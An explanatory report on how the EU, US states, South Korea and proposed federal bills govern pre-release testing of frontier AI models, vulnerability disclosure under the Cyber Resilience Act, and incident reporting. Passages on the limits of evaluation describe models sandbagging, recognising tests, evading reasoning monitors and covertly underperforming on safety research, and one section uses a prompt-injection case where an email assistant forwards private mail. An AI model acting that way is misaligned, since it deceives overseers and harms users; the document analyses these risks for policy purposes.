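A test can understate a model's capabilities if the testers are less skilled than an attacker. Under the Code, testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and must give it the tools it would have in real use. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Where appropriate, they test the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still have dangerous knowledge. The developer also tests the safeguards, including against jailbreaks and further training intended to remove them.

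Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. They may not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and they need relevant expertise and adequate access to the model. There are two ways for a developer to avoid outside evaluation:

- **The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.** It must create no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on the relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or harmless differences, and have no other known difference that would materially increase the risk.
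- **The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to release the model.

A weakness of the first exception is that the comparison may rest on a model that no outsider has tested. The earlier model can be one that went on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, even if it never went through the Code's assessment. The developer must, however, know that model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

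### The report to the AI Office

The developer's Model Report must justify the decision to release and describe the conditions that would invalidate that justification. It includes all the evaluation results needed to understand the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let officials see, for instance, whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the testing software crashed.

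The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but does not have to approve it. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly supplies an interim version, so the Office may not see the full report until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

The developer must update the report when the report's justification has materially weakened, and must normally do so at least every six months for its most capable models. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update to the report, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change.

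Inside the company, the Code separates the people who build models from those who monitor the risks. This matters because the company that decides how much risk to accept also earns the revenue from a release. A company can comply, for example, by assigning the monitoring to a senior executive with no responsibility for research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these rules and provides a checklist for dividing responsibility among oversight, management, monitoring and assurance.

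### Who signed the Code, and its legal weight

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Many of the signatories do not train models large enough for the Safety and Security chapter to apply to them. The chapter's chairs assumed when writing it that it would cover only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission updated it.

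Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). His claim that it went beyond the Act has some basis, since Article 55 does not mention frameworks, risk tiers or a minimum period for testing.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Breaking a commitment in the Code does not automatically breach the Act, because the developer may be able to show that it complied by other means. It would still be in a difficult position, having abandoned the method it told the regulator it would use.

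Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

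### California, New York, Illinois and South Korea

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, work with third parties and protect their models from theft. When they release a new or substantially updated model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments, the results and any involvement of outside evaluators. METR notes that the commitments in the framework are legally binding, so the state can penalise a developer that breaks them.

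New York's amended RAISE Act requires more detail. According to the New York State Senate's text, developers must explain in their framework how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards they apply as a result, and how they review their assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively within the company. They can publish the transparency report when they release the model, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand.

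Illinois also requires an annual audit of the developer's procedures, starting in 2028. The auditor must understand frontier model safety and have no financial interest in the developer. The auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and recommends corrections. The developer then has 30 days to make public a redacted version of the report, together with a summary.

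Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to AI systems above a computation threshold. Operators must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can specify how operators carry out these duties. Article 32 does not make release conditional on the ministry's approval.

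| Rules | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Outside check | Consequence of a bad test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The developer may not proceed until it considers the risk acceptable |
| California SB 53 | The developer | None required | Depends on the developer's framework |
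| New York RAISE Act | The developer | None required | Depends on the developer's framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Annual audit of procedures from 2028 | Depends on the developer's framework |
| South Korea, Article 32 | No level stated in the article | Results go to the ministry | The operator must mitigate the risk |

The state laws also cover the period before release, when a developer's own staff may already be using a model to write code or conduct research. California normally requires large developers to send its emergency services office a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from this internal use. New York will have a similar rule.

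### Following one's own rules or meeting a public standard

California law holds developers to their own promises, so it can treat the same conduct differently. Suppose company A promises not to release a model that can guide a novice through more than half the steps of making a dangerous virus unless it adds certain safeguards. Company B promises only that senior managers will consider the test results. If both companies release models that can guide a novice through 60% of the steps, without those safeguards, company A has broken the law, but company B has complied as long as its managers considered the results.

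Developers therefore have a reason to promise little. Publication weakens this incentive somewhat, because customers, journalists and legislators can see that company B's framework is weaker. New York also allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not expressly prevent a developer from relaxing a threshold that its model has just exceeded.

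A standard set by the state would apply equally to both companies. China's pass marks for generative AI services are one example, though they mainly concern the content of answers. To set a standard for a catastrophic risk such as biological weapons, a legislature would have to decide how much help with making one is too much, and choose a test that measures it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state's law, SB 53, lets them design their own risk management and gives public bodies a role in checking their claims. The report presents the law as a first step and says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models. Verification is weak at present because the law does not require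 an outside evaluation or an audit. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the subject, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California emergency services office.

### Whether a bad result bars release

In the EU, developers that have signed the Code commit not to proceed while they consider the risks unacceptable. Article 55 contains no such ban, but requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. Releasing a model with a serious, unmitigated risk would probably breach that duty whether or not the provider had signed the Code. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability.

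The US state laws do not prohibit the release of a model merely because it is dangerous. A bad test result prevents release only if the developer's own framework requires that. New York will bar large developers from operating unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not test results.

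New York's first version went further by banning the release of some models. Legislators approved it in June 2025, as Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) reported. An earlier print of the bill, from the New York State Legislature, barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or certain crimes committed by a model with limited human involvement. Developers also had to keep records of their tests detailed enough for others to repeat them.

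The replacement covers more potential disasters than the first version because it lowered the threshold for a catastrophe to more than 50 casualties. But it also removed the ban, so it does less to stop a developer from risking such a disaster.

California had already rejected a similar ban. SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required outside audits of developers' safeguards, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI capabilities were developing. An early draft of its successor, SB 53, would have allowed developers to release a model that posed a catastrophic risk if they published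 their reasons for doing so.

The Minnesota Legislature's bill *HF 4532* (2026) would have revived the ban with a much wider scope. It applies to anyone who has trained at least one AI model, with no minimum for computation or revenue. It defines critical harm as at least 25 people killed or injured, including mental injury, or at least $1 million in damage, from broadly the same kinds of cause as in New York. Even a small firm that trained its own spam filter would have to write and publish a safety protocol before deploying it.

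LegiList's *HF 4532* (2026) records that the bill went to a House committee on 23 March 2026. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4509* (2026) lists the addition of a co-author on 7 April as the last action on the Senate companion. Bills do not carry over from one Minnesota legislature to the next, so supporters would have to introduce the bill again in 2027.

### Arguments for and against a ban

Supporters of a ban can point to open-weight models, since a penalty after publication does not retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. A ban would also protect a cautious company from losing customers to a rival that releases a similar model without safeguards, which current state laws may allow.

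The main objection is that there is no agreed way to measure an "unreasonable" risk. Two competent teams could examine the same model and disagree about whether it gives a terrorist significant help, particularly if much of the information is already online. A developer would have to guess how a court would later judge its decision. A company with good lawyers might accept that uncertainty, while a smaller one might abandon a useful product.

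A ban could also discourage thorough testing. If a bad result makes release illegal, a developer has an incentive to choose easy tests or stop testing early. Minimum testing requirements, outside evaluators and detailed records would reduce this problem, so a ban would work better alongside the Code's testing rules than on its own.

New York's original ban would have left the first judgement about a model to its developer, without requiring the state to examine the model before release. The attorney general could have challenged that judgement in court. This would have been much less restrictive than a licensing system, but it would have depended on officials learning about the danger in time.

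The dispute is partly about when to act on incomplete evidence. The California committee cites the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which warns that early rules may prove useless, but that waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared for a sudden advance. *Trust but Verify* notes that some risks have materialised since SB 53 passed, with documented cases of models exploiting previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorised access to databases. These cases weaken the argument that catastrophic misuse is too speculative to regulate, but they do not settle where the limit should be.

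### US federal law and the proposed bills

No US federal law requires developers to evaluate a model's risks before release, as the *AI Threat Prevention Act* notes. The Act is a proposal that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published on 4 December 2026. It would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy certain systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

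Federal testing has so far relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements gave the institute no power to stop a release.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would change this, none of which is law. The publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up evaluations and a regulator within the Commerce Department, with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ in how far the government would control testing and release:

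- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

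The MONITOR Act would change the release decision most, because a developer could no longer release a model on its own judgement. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could see problems during development, when a company can still change how it trains the model. Either system would need enough skilled officials to keep up with frequent releases.

### The limits of model evaluations

All these laws assume that a model's behaviour in tests is evidence of how it will behave in use. That evidence is weaker if the model can recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

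If a model can recognise tests, the results can greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose, using invented rates, that a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. It would then fail only 0.1% of tests, and would have about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests without a failure. If it could not recognise tests, that chance would be less than one in 20,000. A developer that saw no failures might conclude that the true rate was below 0.3%, when it was 1%. No one knows the real rates, which is why the Code requires testers to guard against deception.

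There is also evidence that a model can underperform without disclosing it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as research to improve capabilities. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the difference in behaviour. The experiment did not measure dangerous capabilities, but a similar drop in a pre-release test could make a model look less capable than it is.

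Time also limits testing. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations, not as a strict minimum. The state laws set no period. Before the Code, developers sometimes allowed much less time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. Four weeks is enough to run many automated tests, but it may not be enough to design a new test, recruit experts for comparison and investigate a surprising result. Testers also have less time than users, who can find missed problems over the months after release.

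*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 62–87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would reduce it. Of the experts surveyed, 98% considered such audits technically feasible. The survey did not test whether audits prevent harm.

Even when outsiders take part, the public may not be able to check the results. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, based on access to internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers had to trust METR's judgement. New York's law allows developers to make similar redactions, and the Code requires them to publish summaries of their Model Reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic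 risk.

In the EU, that leaves the AI Office as the main outside reader of the full reports. The Commission can also evaluate models itself (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff shortly before its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100.

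## Finding, fixing and publishing vulnerabilities

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way for software companies to handle outsiders' reports of security flaws, began as a voluntary custom. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make it compulsory for most connected products from 11 December 2027. The Act mentions AI only where it refers to the AI Act. It covers a chatbot's phone app but generally not a chatbot available only in a browser.

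### From a private report to a public advisory

Suppose a researcher finds that an AI email assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages, so that a stranger could make it forward private mail. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Disclosure would normally go as follows:

1. The researcher reads the supplier's disclosure policy, which explains where to send reports, which flaws the supplier accepts and what testing it permits. The supplier acknowledges the report.
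2. Engineers reproduce the attack and work out which versions it affects. If the cause is in another company's component, they pass the report on.
3. The supplier rates the severity, usually with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score runs from 0 to 10 and depends on how easy the attack is and how badly it damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems.
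4. The supplier develops a fix. If that takes time, it may first switch off the affected feature, in this case automatic forwarding.
5. It distributes the update and tells users what they need to install or change.
6. The supplier and the researcher publish an advisory. It usually carries a CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same vulnerability.

A supplier could abuse the secrecy before step 6 by doing nothing, so many finders set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. A developer may need longer to retrain a model than to correct a few lines of code.

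### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The duties are in Article 13 and Annex I, Part II, of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). They fall on the manufacturer, which for software means whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The manufacturer must:

- keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory that lists at least the product's top-level components
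- test and review the product's security regularly
- adopt and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, and give an address for reports
- remedy vulnerabilities "without delay", according to the risk they pose
- distribute security updates securely and free of charge, with advice for users
- publish a description of each fixed vulnerability, its severity and what users should do.

The manufacturer may wait to publish a vulnerability until users have had a chance to install the update, if it can justify the delay. Users must also be able to reach the manufacturer by some means other than an automated tool such as a chatbot. If the manufacturer finds a vulnerability in someone else's component, including free open-source code, it must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. Separate rules, in force since September 2026, require it to notify the authorities when attackers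 are exploiting a vulnerability.

The Cyber Resilience Act does not require a patch for every vulnerability. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document that is not an official position, gives two examples. A smart home hub that lets remote attackers run their own code may need an immediate patch. A router containing a faulty library that its software never calls may need only a note in the documentation, and the manufacturer can remove the library in the next regular release. If a very serious vulnerability has no adequate remedy, the manufacturer may have to withdraw or recall the product.

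These duties last for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The period must reflect how long people will use the product. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* gives the example of an industrial component in use for 15 to 20 years, which would need support for far longer than the minimum. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends, and each security update must stay available for at least ten years.

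For software, the manufacturer may fix only the latest version if users of older versions can move to it without paying for the upgrade or for new equipment. This could cause trouble for a business that has adapted its work to one AI model, because the free upgrade may include a different model that answers the same questions differently.

To prevent forced changes of this kind, the Act requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. The Commission accepts in its FAQ that this is sometimes not feasible, for instance when the safer replacement for a faulty part of a PDF reader rejects some files that used to open. A retrained model is an even clearer example, because the same parameters produce both the safer behaviour and everything else the model does.

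Products already on sale before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. The duty to notify the authorities applies to these products even if they are unmodified.

### Does the Act cover chatbots?

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning commercially supplied hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. It also covers a product's "remote data processing" if the manufacturer designed the remote software, or had it designed, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it.

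Early readers disagreed about what this meant for cloud services. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, complained in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) that the recitals appeared to exclude cloud services while other passages could be read as including them all. The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) mentioned "download or remote access" as ways of supplying software.

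The final guidance of 27 July 2026 is clearer. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Act covers software only if users receive it in a form they can run on their own systems, so software that runs remotely is usually outside the Act. CMS reads the guidance the same way and concludes that a standalone web app is not covered. The guidance does not bind the courts, but a chatbot offered only as a hosted service is probably outside the Act.

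The position changes if the provider also offers an app. The app is a product, and it cannot produce answers without the provider's servers, so the server software it depends on is part of the product too. On this reading, the product also includes the model.

| AI product | Covered by the Cyber Resilience Act? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot available only in a browser | No |
| Chatbot with a phone or desktop app | Yes, including the provider's own remote software that the app needs |
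| Model sold only as an online service to other businesses | No, but a business that builds it into an app must assess the risks it brings |
| App built on another company's hosted model | The app is covered; its maker treats the model like an outside component |
| Robot, connected toy or smart home assistant | Yes; connected toys with social features and smart home assistants face stricter assessment |
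| Medical device | No, because the EU has separate rules for these devices |
| Free open-source software that nobody monetises | No, though an organisation that supports it may have lighter duties |

Since many large chatbots have apps, the exclusion matters most for business tools used in a browser, such as the recruitment software described earlier. For cloud services, the Act's recitals refer to a separate EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which applies to medium-sized and larger providers. NIS2 regulates how an organisation protects its networks and systems, but it does not give customers the product-specific rights in the Cyber Resilience Act, such as a published end date for support.

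Apps built on someone else's hosted model are a weak point. The draft guidance would have the app's maker check the outside provider and protect the app against it, for example by limiting the data it can reach. But a major change to the outside service, such as replacing the model, would not count as a substantial modification of the app. The app's maker may have to revise its risk assessment, but it would not need a new conformity assessment.

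It is less certain how the Cyber Resilience Act applies to open-weight models. The Act defines software as computer code. The program that runs a model fits that definition, but a file of numerical parameters does not obviously do so. The Act's exemption for free software requires a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the software freely. Some open-weight licences restrict commercial use or forbid certain applications, so models published under them may not qualify. The Commission has indicated that it may publish guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act interact.

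### The link to Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act spares manufacturers from proving the same thing twice. A high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the following are all true:

- The product meets the security requirements in Annex I, Part I.
- The manufacturer's procedures meet the vulnerability handling requirements in Part II.
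- The declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The last condition matters most for AI. Article 15 mentions poisoned training data and adversarial examples, but Annex I does not. A manufacturer that has dealt only with ordinary software vulnerabilities would struggle to demonstrate the required protection. Article 12 also does not cover accuracy and robustness, so the manufacturer has to establish those separately.

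For products with high-risk AI, the AI Act's conformity assessment procedure normally covers the cybersecurity requirements of both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. Products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, such as password managers and firewalls, are an exception. If such a product needs an outside cybersecurity assessment, the manufacturer must still get one even if the AI Act would allow self-assessment, so adding high-risk AI does not remove the requirement.

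Article 12 applies only to products that the Cyber Resilience Act covers. The provider of a recruitment tool that runs entirely in a browser cannot use it and must show compliance with Article 15 directly. Neither route has a finished standard. The AI Act's cybersecurity standard is still a draft. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an unofficial guide, no standard yet gave a presumption of conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act at that date.

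### ETSI's standard, US medical devices and the Scholars' Draft

The European standards body ETSI published a voluntary standard, EN 304 223, in late 2025. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, it is specific to AI. It covers models as well as systems, and hosted services as well as downloads. *Europe's New AI Security Standard* (Woolslayer, 2026) describes its main requirements. Organisations must publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and test AI systems for security before release. Developers must supply patches where possible, notify the businesses that operate their systems, and plan for models they cannot easily update. They must also treat a major update as a new release and test it again.

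The standard uses "shall" for these points, but it binds only organisations that choose to follow it. Woolslayer expects it to influence audits and purchasing, which is plausible because a hospital or bank can write a standard into a contract. He works for HackerOne, which sells disclosure programmes and red-teaming, so he has an interest in the standard's success.

The strictest US federal rule of this kind applies to medical devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattacks. An AI tool for reading scans will often qualify. Before selling such a device, the manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a software bill of materials and a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities, including coordinated disclosure.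 It must fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a reasonable regular cycle and must fix, as soon as possible, critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks.

Section 524B makes the disclosure process part of the application, so an official can object to a poor plan before any patient uses the device. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, most manufacturers will assess their own procedures, and an authority may look at them only after something has gone wrong. The American rule is much narrower, however, and does not cover a general chatbot, even if patients ask it for medical advice.

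Article 55 of China's unofficial Scholars' Draft covers telling users about risks. China's binding rules on vulnerabilities in network products require both repairs and prompt reports to the government.

### When the flaw is in the model

The disclosure process works well for an ordinary bug in an AI product, such as a web page that shows one customer another's chat history. Engineers can find the faulty code, correct it and test the fix. The process works less well for tendencies a model acquired in training, because these are spread across billions of parameters along with the model's useful abilities.

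To deal with such a tendency, the developer can filter inputs and outputs, limit what the model can do, or train it further. Filters catch known wordings but may miss new ones. Further training can make the model refuse harmless questions or can weaken an unrelated skill, so the developer needs to test each fix broadly for new failures.

Limiting the model's powers is often the most reliable fix. If the email assistant cannot forward mail without the user's approval, a hidden instruction does much less damage, even if the model obeys it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) also recommends enforcing such limits outside the model. It notes that recent catalogues of attacks on AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) appeared too late to influence the early drafts of the AI Act's cybersecurity standard.

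Confirming a report is also harder, because a model may respond differently each time. If an attack works in 2% of attempts, an engineer who tries it 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it work (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67) and may wrongly reject the report. After a fix, the engineer would need 149 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate had fallen below 2%. A useful report must therefore state how often the attack worked and against which version of the model. If the model is hosted, that version may no longer be available when someone tries to check the report.

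CVSS scores can also be misleading. The base score is zero if a flaw does not affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that encourages a distressed teenager to self-harm may affect none of these, in which case the flaw would score zero. The CVE catalogue was designed to identify vulnerabilities in particular products and versions, but a single jailbreak may work on models from several companies and then stop working on some of them after an unannounced update.

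Lawyers also have to decide which of these flaws are vulnerabilities. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. The email attack clearly fits this definition. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot write something rude at the user's request fits poorly, because nobody has attacked the user or the system's data. A jailbreak that produces help with a serious crime falls in between, and EU law defines cyber threats broadly enough to include harm to other people. Bias and factual errors that occur without an attacker would normally fall outside the definition, though they may breach other rules.

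Whether jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities affects whether a product can go on sale. Annex I requires manufacturers to supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, on the basis of their risk assessment. If every jailbreak counted, the provider of almost any chatbot app would know of some when it launched. The provider would then have to argue that its risk assessment justified the release, for instance because the safeguards left little chance of serious harm.

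### Reports from outsiders

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a disclosure system for general-purpose AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They use the word "flaw" instead of "vulnerability" so that the system would also cover harmful behaviour that needs no attacker. They recommend three changes:

- Researchers would submit standard reports that identify the system and version, describe the flaw and its effects, and estimate how severe and common it is.
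- Providers would run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws, and would promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules.
- A shared system would pass reports to every company and public body that the flaw might affect.

The third change would help most with jailbreaks that work on several models. At present, someone who finds one has to contact each developer separately and may not know which ones to contact. But a shared system would also create a valuable collection of working attacks, so whoever ran it would need strong security and strict access rules.

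Many companies do not even accept vulnerability reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% offered no reporting channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Vendors generally accepted reports about unauthorised access to data or model theft, but often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). It is understandable that a vendor expecting thousands of reports about wrong answers would exclude them, but excluding jailbreaks also means rejecting reports from researchers who have found a reliable way to bypass a model's safeguards against giving dangerous instructions.

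Researchers who test a product take a legal risk. Finding a jailbreak usually requires breaking the provider's terms of use. The provider may close the researchers' accounts, and in some countries they could face a civil claim or prosecution for unauthorised access. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this policy does not prevent private lawsuits, and it is unclear how far it covers tests for bias or harmful content. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting such AI research from the law against bypassing digital locks. It found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' own terms and account controls, which an exemption would not have changed.

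Longpre and other researchers had already called for two protections in 2024. A legal safe harbour would stop companies from suing people who test in good faith, and a technical one would stop companies from closing the testers' accounts. Companies have reason to be cautious because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. A provider that sees someone repeatedly asking for weapons instructions cannot easily tell which one that person is, and if it waits for an explanation, it may be helping a real attacker.

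Clear conditions would reduce that problem. A provider could protect people who register beforehand, avoid other users' data, stop once they have shown that the flaw exists, and report it privately. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice already bars signatories from retaliating against independent evaluators they have admitted, if the evaluators meet similar conditions. Signatories also normally may not delay publication for more than 30 business days. These rules do not help researchers whom no company has admitted.

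The Cyber Resilience Act gives outsiders only limited protection. Anyone may voluntarily report a vulnerability to the authorities, and the report itself does not increase that person's liability or create new obligations for them. But the Act does not affect criminal investigations or legalise the testing that led to the report. A researcher who broke into a system to find a flaw can still be prosecuted for the break-in after reporting the flaw.

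### AI tools that find vulnerabilities

The Act's process depends on manufacturers keeping up with the people who look for weaknesses, and AI tools now do much of the searching. Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that these tools have undermined four assumptions behind the Act: that finding vulnerabilities takes scarce experts, that a manufacturer can know its product's exploitable weaknesses on the day of sale, that exploitation is rare enough to notice, and that fixes can keep pace with discovery.

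He cites experiments from 2024 and 2025, which used much weaker models than those available now. In one, an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known vulnerabilities when it had their published descriptions, but only 7% without them. In the final of a US government competition in August 2025, AI systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and 18 real, previously unknown ones, at about $152 per task.

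He also cites an analysis of 3,549 vulnerabilities with known exploits. The median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. These figures probably exaggerate the trend. If the analysis groups vulnerabilities by year of disclosure, the recent ones have not been public long enough for slow exploits to appear, which pulls the median down. The sample also leaves out the many vulnerabilities that nobody exploits. But the share exploited within 24 hours rose from 19% to 58%, which is a large change even allowing for this bias.

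On this view, a manufacturer can follow every rule and still sell a product that becomes easy to attack a week later, even though no one has changed it. Only a substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment. Mayoral-Vilches would require continuous testing by AI agents and a new assessment when attackers' abilities improve markedly.

The Act partly addresses this. Its duties continue after the sale, so a manufacturer that learns of a serious vulnerability a week later must deal with it without delay. Orrick reports that, under the final guidance, manufacturers must check whether new threats call for different security tests rather than simply repeat the same ones at intervals. A manufacturer could therefore already need AI tools to test its product properly. Mayoral-Vilches himself accepts that the Act can cope with more reports, since it lets manufacturers deal with the most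 dangerous vulnerabilities first.

Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. In 23 contests between AI agents, the defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, while the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the defenders also had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion. This suggests a rough balance, at least where both sides have similar models and the defender can change the system immediately.

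Many manufacturers cannot fix a vulnerability quickly. A chatbot's provider can change its servers within hours, but a robot's maker may have to check that an update is physically safe and then wait for owners to install it. The requirement to act "without delay" allows for this, but attackers do not have to wait for the update. The argument about speed is therefore strongest for physical products and weakest for hosted AI, much of which the Act does not cover.

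Mayoral-Vilches tested his remedy, an AI defender, on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. On the humanoid, an attacking agent achieved 79% of its objectives without the defender and 14% with it. On the mower, the defender cut the attacker's success rate from 75% to 8%. His employer, Alias Robotics, builds tools of this kind, so an independent test would be more convincing. He also acknowledges that an AI defender gives attackers a new target and that small manufacturers would have to bear the cost of running it.

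## Reporting vulnerabilities and incidents to authorities

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn authorities in the EU within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products. China allows two days but requires a report even if nobody has exploited the vulnerability. Most AI laws require a report only after serious harm, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, does not yet apply to any product.

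| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited vulnerabilities | Attackers are using a vulnerability in the product | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | In force |
| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incidents | An incident seriously affects the product's security | 24 hours, then 72 hours; final report one month after the 72-hour report | As above | In force |
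| AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system causes a serious incident | 2 days (critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement); 10 days (death); 15 days (other cases) | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | No system covered before 2 December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | A model with systemic risk is involved in a serious incident | 2 days (critical infrastructure); 5 days (serious cybersecurity breach); 10 days (death); 15 days (other serious harm) | AI Office | Voluntary |
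| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office within the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, as in California | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
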